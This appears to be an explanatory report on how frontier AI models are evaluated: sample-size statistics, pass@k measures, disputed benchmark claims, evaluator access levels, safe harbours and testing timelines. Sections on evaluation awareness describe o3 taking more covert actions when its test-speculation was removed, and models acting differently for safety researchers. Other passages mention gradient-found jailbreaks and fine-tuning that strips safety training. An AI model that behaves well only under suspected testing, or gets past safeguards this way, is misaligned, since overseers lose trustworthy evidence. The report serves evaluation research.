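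Comparisons with earlier models have another weakness, which McCaslin and colleagues describe as a ratchet. Each new model looks only a little more capable than the last, while the absolute level of capability keeps rising. Comparisons with human experts can also mislead. If the experts had too little time or no reason to try hard, their scores will be low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

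### The version and the effort

SecureBio tested a launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The scores therefore support claims about what the model knows, but not claims about the released product.

For claims about safeguards, the test date matters as much as the model version. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on a test of refusals changed from one day to the next, which is evidence that companies were adjusting safeguards after release.

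Readers often can't check the elicitation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template, the answer length limit or the amount of reasoning allowed. A low score from an unknown setup is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

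### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose a system card reports that a model failed at a hacking task in all 50 attempts. If the model's true success rate is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

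Zero successes in 50 attempts therefore leave room for a true success rate of up to 5.8%.

That may sound low, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of ten attempts fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

By the same arithmetic, someone who makes ten independent attempts against a safeguard that stops 95% of attacks has a 40% chance of getting through. The table combines the two calculations for tests of different sizes in which the model never succeeded.

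| Attempts in the test, all failed | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | The same rate over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. The calculations also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. A model that always solves 5% of tasks and never solves the others has an average success rate of 5%, but giving it ten attempts at the same task doesn't improve its chances. Similarly, 50 runs of one task are weak evidence about performance on other tasks. A reader should therefore check the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs. Repeated attempts are a greater concern if an attacker can easily tell when one has worked.

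### One try, many tries, every try

The same answers can produce very different scores, depending on how the testers count them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

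Kelly and colleagues calculated several measures from these answers. In the table, *n* is the number of answers to a question, *c* is the number of correct ones, and C(*a*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four items from *a*. The last column shows a model that gets five of its six answers right.

| Measure | What it estimates | Formula | Five of six correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | The chance that one answer is right | *c*/*n* | 83% |
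| pass@4 | The chance that at least one of four answers is right | 1 − C(*n* − *c*, 4)/C(*n*, 4) | 100% |
| pass^4 | The chance that all four answers are right | C(*c*, 4)/C(*n*, 4) | 33% |

The strictest measure multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four questions in a family, so the model has to get all 16 answers right. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. All five scored 100% when one correct answer anywhere in a family was enough, but they averaged 86% when every answer had to be right.

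Small gaps between models also widen on stricter measures. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. Without its refusals, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score also rose from 63.1% to 80.5% when the testers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

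The right measure depends on the claim. A claim that a model can't do something dangerous should rest on many tries, because an attacker may need it to succeed only once. If the claim is that a model reliably refuses, the safeguard has to work every time, which calls for a measure like pass^4 that requires success on all four tries. Single-try scores tend to understate the danger in the first case and overstate the protection in the second.

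The choice of questions also affects scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI similarly warns that the error rates on its test of forbidden content don't represent average traffic, because it built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Treating those rates as typical would overstate how often the model fails.

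### When outsiders get a different figure

Most published scores come from only one party. In the results that Reuel and colleagues collected, this was true of 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, so a gap between a developer's figure and an outsider's doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

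When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model could answer 25% of the questions in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, later measured about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported. The innocent explanation is that they tested different things. OpenAI's research chief had said the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. The versions of o3 may also have differed, and OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

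The less innocent explanation would be that OpenAI trained on the answers. It had commissioned and funded the 300 problems at the core of the test, a relationship that Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits the institute hadn't communicated clearly enough. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI also saw many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred it from training on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate set private. Training on the answers should have raised Epoch AI's result too, unless OpenAI had done it only with the earlier version. The difference in computing power is a simpler explanation, though OpenAI still put the more flattering figure in the headline.

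In April 2025, Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The score put the model just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it belonged to a different version from the one Meta released for download. The released version ranked 32nd when The Decoder (2025) checked, although the differences between models' scores were often marginal.

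Meta said it had been experimenting, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The announcement did attribute the score to an "experimental chat version", but LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (both quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then changed its rules. This is harder to excuse than the o3 case, because Meta used one model's score to advertise another. A careful reader could have caught the problem from the word "experimental".

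*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between the models that testers usually examine and the chatbots that people use. Seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems received identical questions through the chat website and through the programming interface (API) that developers and testers use. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

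Chatbots add hidden instructions and use their own settings, which could innocently explain why they behave differently from the API. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by changing the instructions and settings on the API, but this didn't reliably remove the difference. Another possible explanation is that a company sends some chatbot users to a cheaper variant of the model. The researchers couldn't determine whether this happens, because companies don't generally reveal which checkpoint produced an answer. Either way, a safety score from the API may not hold for the chatbot.

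### The cyber claims for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than earlier models at finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it offered it only to selected organisations, to secure their own software, through Project Glasswing. Sceptics called this hype, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and its release hadn't caused a catastrophe. Wiblin, a podcast host who had publicised the danger, also had doubts, and put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

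Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to answer its title question from public evidence. It first split the claim into two abilities, finding software flaws and exploiting them. Finding a flaw means, for example, spotting a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that lets an attacker crash the program or run their own code. An attack needs both, but a model could improve at only one.

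For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The review also explained why the sceptics had seen so little difference. Some published tests had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. On many of the older benchmarks, models were also already scoring near the maximum, so a better model had little room to improve on them. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the gap.

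Epoch AI concluded that the leap in exploitation was real. The evidence is good, though the leap would be much less dramatic at the lower end of the interval, three months. Many of the scores came from developers' own publications. Of the four benchmarks that raised Mythos Preview's result most, one was Anthropic's own, but another came from the UK's AI Security Institute, so the finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's word alone. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But, as Quinn reported, the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

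One of the institute's results shows why sample size matters. Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A model with no successes in ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. If Mythos Preview and one rival were equally good and had three successes between them, Mythos Preview would have all three about one time in ten. So the comparison with any single rival is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, although the failure of all the others strengthens that evidence. Epoch AI left this result out of its index because the institute hadn't published the model's average progress.

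The benchmarks also differed in how success was counted. The institute reported single-try averages, while Anthropic allowed eight tries on its own test and OpenAI reported results over 12 or 16. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent try would score 5% on the institute's measure, 34% over eight tries and 56% over 16. Scores on the same benchmark can still be compared if everyone counted success the same way, but scores on different benchmarks can't.

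The claim about finding flaws was harder to check because every public benchmark for it was saturated. Epoch AI looked instead at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview came into use. Companies in Project Glasswing also praised the model. Mozilla rated it on a par with elite security researchers, although it hadn't found any new kinds of flaw.

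But the organisations had also started to search much harder. Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security startup AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. The most direct evidence came from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

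Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview very capable at finding flaws in code but couldn't say how much better it was than its predecessors on a fixed budget. Epoch AI thought the main advantages were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws were serious, both of which save people time. A fairer comparison would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget, and count the real flaws each found. The closest test Epoch AI knew of was a private Anthropic benchmark, which also measured exploitation.

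## What access outside evaluators need

Epoch AI had to judge Claude Mythos Preview mostly from published scores and other organisations' accounts. An evaluator who can test a model directly learns more, but how much more depends on the access the developer gives. Two evaluators may both say they tested a model before release, even if one sent it questions for a few days and the other spent a month examining its internal workings.

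### Model, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. White-box access gives them full access to the model's internals. Even black-box access can include much that customers never get, such as earlier checkpoints, a version not trained to refuse requests, and the option to turn off safety filters.

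The information covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's internal tests, and the safeguards. Disclosure on each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal tests, minimal disclosure is a bare statement about the results. Substantial disclosure adds methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts.

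The time evaluators get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

Giving evaluators generous access in one respect only partly makes up for restricting it in another. Evaluators with a month of queries and a full description of the training data may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. And evaluators given a thousand pages of internal reports can't read them all in three days.

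### What each kind of access makes possible

Developers limit how many queries an ordinary account can send, which limits the sample. By the arithmetic in the previous section, ruling out a success rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 failed attempts. Log-probabilities can shorten the work. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. The chance that it writes one particular answer of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given the ones before it:

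P(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a model gives a forbidden one-token answer once in 10,000 times, an evaluator who sees only outputs needs thousands of queries to detect it. An evaluator who sees the log-probabilities can read the answer's probability from a single query. This method works only for wordings the evaluator thought to check, and it works less well if the model reasons at length before answering.

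If outside evaluators can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, refusals won't lower its scores on tests of ability. Switching off the filters outside the model removes another possible cause of failure on these tests.

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Some developers show customers only a summary of it. An evaluator who reads the raw text can learn that a low score came from a refusal, or that the model deliberately chose a wrong answer. However, the text may leave out what drove the answer.

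Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on data the evaluator chooses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model learns what a thief could make it do after stealing its weights, or what anyone could make it do if the developer published them.

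A deeper level of access includes activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its output, and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter that output. Gradients let a program search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Activations can support a claim that something is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Queries may or may not turn up examples of pandering. But if a classifier can't tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't using that information.

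Developers can provide this access without handing over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run any procedure they like on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They say this permits every test that full white-box access permits.

Some evidence lies outside the model altogether:

- **Training data** can show whether test questions leaked into it, or whether somebody planted material to corrupt the model. Outside researchers have found child-abuse images in widely used public datasets whose users had overlooked them.
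- **Internal test results** show outsiders where the developer has already looked. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings didn't contradict its own, but only the full results would have let METR check.
- **Incident records** cover failures nobody thought to test for. An outsider sending queries to the finished model could not have discovered the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk.
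- **Interviews with staff** can establish why the company made a decision and who objected. Charnock and colleagues leave interviews out of their taxonomy, which concerns tests of dangerous abilities, but a claim about a company's conduct is hard to check without them. Evaluators with employee-like access get the most from such conversations.

### Access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. The levels describe only access, unlike Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give.

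| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; checkpoints; version without refusals; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks tokens; the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
| Information | The model's standing instructions; sensitive topics in the training data; statements about internal tests; safeguards and their performance | Tool and sampling settings; detailed methods behind the internal results | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules for staff access |
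| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates; models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability; release decisions that depend on the result |
| Term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that involves. The Code recognises three standards that could count as appropriate, and the researchers matched an access level to each. They treat AL1 as the minimum and warn that meeting the first or second standard doesn't guarantee compliance.

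The Code's wording suggests that AL1 will often not be enough. In the first recital of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the mapping is right, AL2 should be normal for the most capable models. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain.

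When these levels were proposed, the access evaluators actually got fell well short of them. Even AL1 includes 20 business days, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. No outside evaluator had piloted AL3's white-box access on a closed model.

Papers also differ in how they use the labels. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the same three levels but move the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions from AL1 to AL2. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues generally class it as grey-box. An evaluation report should therefore list what the evaluators could do and use the level only as a heading, if at all.

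### Matching access to the claim

An evaluator negotiating access can ask for whatever is needed to test the claim at hand. The table lists the minimum access that could produce serious evidence for or against some common claims. More access would usually strengthen the evidence.

| Claim | Least access that could test it | Why less won't do |
|---|---|---|
| The released product refuses harmful requests | An ordinary account, enough queries and permission to attack | Published refusal rates cover only the developer's own prompts |
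| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Queries to a version without refusals or filters, with tools and visible reasoning | A refusal looks like a failure |
| The filters stop what the model lets through | Filters on and off, with their responses visible | The evaluator can't tell which layer blocked a request |
| The model stays safe if a user fine-tunes it | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Queries test only the unmodified model |
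| The model behaves as well in use as in tests | Raw reasoning, activations and a way to suppress the model's suspicion of a test | Good behaviour may depend on that suspicion |
| Nobody has planted a backdoor | Activations, gradients and searchable training data | The trigger may be an input nobody would try |
| High scores don't come from memorised answers | Searchable training data, or queries with new questions | Old questions may have leaked |
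| Internal tests found nothing worse than the company published | Full internal reports and transcripts | An attestation repeats the claim |
| The company followed its own framework | Dated decision records, incident records and interviews | The model holds no evidence about the decision |

Even with the access listed, evaluators can't prove the backdoor claim, because methods for interpreting a model's internals are still immature. Almost anybody could test the first claim if the company allowed it.

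### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests alone can't support a rigorous audit, mainly because such tests can reveal dangerous answers but can't rule them out. There are too many possible inputs to try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and the worst failures may come from inputs that no person would think of. Some of the most effective attacks on language models are strings of apparent gibberish that a program found by following gradients.

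Queries also test the whole system at once, so if a harmful request fails, the evaluator can't see whether the model declined or a filter intervened. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. And when a test does find a problem, the output shows little about its cause.

Casper and colleagues point out that attackers built some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box methods on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. An evaluator limited to queries may therefore have weaker tools than a determined attacker, and has far less time than all attackers together. This is a good answer to developers who might argue that query-only tests are realistic because outside attackers have no access to the internals either.

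*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators need at least black-box access. It reasons that such access gives evidence about the actual system, works the same way whatever the system's internals, produces results faithful to how the system would behave in practice, and carries less risk for the developer. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since an evaluator would still need queries to connect a finding about activations to something the model does. But queries can't support a broad claim of safety, so a report based on them alone should say that the evaluators looked for failures in a certain way and for a certain time.

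Several of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models for deception and would benefit from deeper access, but the argument about inputs doesn't depend on who makes it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes tests of behaviour in particular less reliable, because if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it will get a good report and then act differently in use. When Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found low rates of deception but couldn't rule out that these were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

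Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, explains why evaluators need more access when a model may suspect it is being tested. The effect of this suspicion on behaviour can be measured. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through a test. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access can't run this check because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

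Second, a model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview's activations at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. A later Anthropic method that translates activations into text found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time in a model that never mentioned it. An evaluator reading only the chain of thought would have missed all of those cases.

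Developers can partly counter evaluation awareness by suppressing the internal patterns associated with it. When Anthropic did this in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same control. It also wants them to have, at a minimum, access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, intermediate activations and versions with fewer safeguards. It further asks for parity, meaning that outside evaluators get every kind of access the developer's own testers used unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

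The o3 experiments are good evidence because the effect ran in the expected direction both ways. The figures from activations are less certain, since a detector may respond to prompts that merely look artificial. Apollo Research goes further than either result when it says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box test. Evaluation awareness matters much less for a claim that a model can't do something, unless the model is hiding the ability. Parity with the developer is still a modest request, because a developer that has already built a tool to suppress evaluation awareness, and relied on it for its own safety conclusions, has little reason to make outsiders test without it.

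### Models that recognise the user

A model may also respond to who seems to be asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the evaluator Transluce, tested this with 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people at the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
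- invented members of the American public, as the baseline

The researchers supplied each identity through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which shows the model the logged-in user's email address. They added a note with the person's name and background. Claude then did four kinds of task unrelated to the user, with about 100 items in each. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard questions, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest.

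On average, the effects were statistically significant but too small to notice in ordinary use. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 percentage points less confident of solving a problem. It gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. It reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often in the behaviour task, and refused borderline requests about as often as it did for anyone else.

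A few names produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points and Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. For Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI, suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects. These results describe how models react to names, not the people themselves.

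Zhong and colleagues then told 24 models from six families that the user was Askell. Stated confidence fell in 22 of them, significantly in 16. Some models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in 63% of cases. But the newest Claude and GPT models almost never did, so an evaluator reading their reasoning would probably not notice the effect.

The study's four tasks overstate how widespread the effect is, because the researchers first ran a small pilot and dropped tasks that showed no effect, including one in which the model judged whether others had cheated. Most of the outcomes are statements or grades rather than performance on serious work. The ranking of names also differs between models, and Askell came 45th on the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

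However, an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranked second on GLM-5.2. One identity out of 280 is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that a model might behave differently when evaluators log in under their employer's name. Evaluators could guard against this with little extra work by repeating part of a test from accounts that look like ordinary customers', if the developer allows it.

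### What developers stand to lose

Giving evaluators access is also risky for the developer. The weights are its most valuable asset, because anyone who copies them has the model. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a list of weaknesses in a filter is useful to attackers. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack, and even an honest evaluator ends up storing hazardous transcripts. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

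The developer's staff also have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the evaluators. A longer evaluation may delay a release, or the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the evaluators finish testing a version that nobody will use.

The most relevant accident involved Meta, which gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had distributed the weights themselves, which it could have avoided by giving researchers access through an interface to its own servers. Hurel and colleagues also list cases that have nothing to do with evaluators, such as a Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. They concede that many of their examples do not involve third-party evaluation and that some of the threats are hypothetical. Casper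 and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater danger than evaluators, since rival companies are always trying to recruit them.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies and evaluators. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how far each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access clearly helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

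| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Internal test results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

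The matrix is useful because it separates the vague objection that deeper access is dangerous into specific risks. A company worried about theft should look hardest at who can read the system's internals, while one worried about tampering can still let evaluators read them. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after the evaluation add to the risk at every level of access, but any security department routinely deals with both.

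The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they don't measure how much risk an evaluator adds. Queries are rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, even though every paying customer can already send them. Changing a model's internals is rated the most dangerous type of access overall, and it includes the fine-tuning that Apollo Research wants as a minimum. But an evaluator who fine-tunes an isolated copy can't tamper with the model that customers use.

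Proposed remedies include isolated fine-tuning, secure enclaves (protected computing environments where evaluators can work on the weights but not export them), and tiered access based on an evaluator's clearance and the scope of the test. Accounts should expire automatically, and contracts should require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data afterwards. Casper and colleagues add secure rooms at the developer's offices, and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose roughly 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites in person. They also describe an arrangement in which evaluators develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

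Some of these measures could weaken the evaluation they protect. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions. This helps detect theft, but it also shows the developer the test questions, which it could use to train later models. A ban on exporting anything might leave evaluators without the transcripts they need to defend an unwelcome finding. An access agreement should specify who may read the logs, bar the developer from training on them, and let evaluators keep enough evidence to support their findings. Enclaves could protect both sides' secrets, but according to Charnock and colleagues, such tools are still slow for large computations and awkward to run.

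### Testing without an invitation

Most researchers never get a negotiated agreement. They test released products through ordinary accounts, and the terms of service often forbid what a safety test involves, such as trying to get round the safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found such terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and other companies. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation, or sue. In the US, it might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that bars circumventing technical protections.

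Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, which makes the cases hard to check. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Their evidence that company rules deter research comes from informal discussions with colleagues. Those discussions leave out anyone who gave up at the start, so the true effect may be larger.

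Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also tries not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and offers a transparent appeal when it does. Researchers have to report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop if they come across other people's private data. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to give guidance on it.

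The main difficulty is who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours at the time but reserved that decision for themselves, which gives little reassurance to researchers whose findings might embarrass them. Companies fear that attackers will pose as researchers. The legal commitment handles this fairly well because a court can examine afterwards what somebody did. The technical commitment is harder to design because the company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious activity is happening. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and answer for any misuse. This would take the decision away from the company, although researchers without an institution might still struggle to get access.

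Adoption has been partial. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic research related to model safety", though its scope remained ambiguous. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security researchers more permissive models, but only for cybersecurity. Three months later Hurel and colleagues still described access decisions as ad hoc and still proposed safe-harbour clauses.

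They also want developers and evaluators to agree on how to report flaws. Security researchers already tell the company privately and publish once it has had time to respond. Reporting AI flaws takes more coordination, because an attack developed on one company's model may work on another's. If a researcher tells only one developer, the others remain exposed, but publishing immediately also informs attackers. A 90-day deadline may also achieve less than it does for ordinary software. In that time, a developer can train a model to refuse the reported prompts and, as Casper and colleagues warn, still not fix the underlying weakness.

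## How an outside test of a model is run

Once evaluators have access to a model, they still have to decide what the test is for. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, distinguishes three purposes: outsiders can confirm a developer's own results, check whether its conclusions hold up under different methods, or add expertise and staff that the company lacks.

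To confirm a result, evaluators may rerun the developer's tests, usually the ones with surprising results or scores close to a threshold. This can expose a mistake in the original run, or a score that changes when somebody rewords the prompt. A review of the test's design can show that it measured the wrong thing, which a rerun can't, but reviewers who only read documents will miss errors in how the developer ran the test.

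To check robustness, evaluators choose their own tests or their own ways of attacking the safeguards. A conclusion that holds under these tests is stronger, because a different method is unlikely to share a flaw in the developer's method. A company can also improve its own test by bringing in expertise, such as a virologist to help write a biology test, but the result is still a first-party check under the ISO/IEC definitions.

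The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work and governance. That suits its members, who also decide when to call in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. They are right that outsiders can't replace internal staff, since nobody who sees a model for three weeks can do the work of people who follow it throughout training. But that doesn't mean the developer should decide when outsiders come in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also saw limits to outside testing, and in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* it judged the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

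### Agreeing the question and the terms

The evaluator and the developer first agree on the claim to test, the model version, the dates, the evaluator's access, and who decides what to publish. AISI tries to work backwards from a route to harm, asking which ability an attacker would need. It aims eventually to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold.

The most common fault in an outside test is a question too broad for the test to answer, such as whether a model is safe. One sign of this is a report that gives a general verdict without listing the risks the evaluators left out. The terms of the evaluator's agreement with the developer can also be faulty. If the findings appear only as a paragraph in the developer's system card, the evaluator may have had no right to publish its own account.

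### Receiving the checkpoint

The developer then gives the evaluator a checkpoint, often a few days or weeks before release. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The table lists some of these times and their source reports. The last row is from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

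| Model and release | Evaluator | Testing time | Primary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
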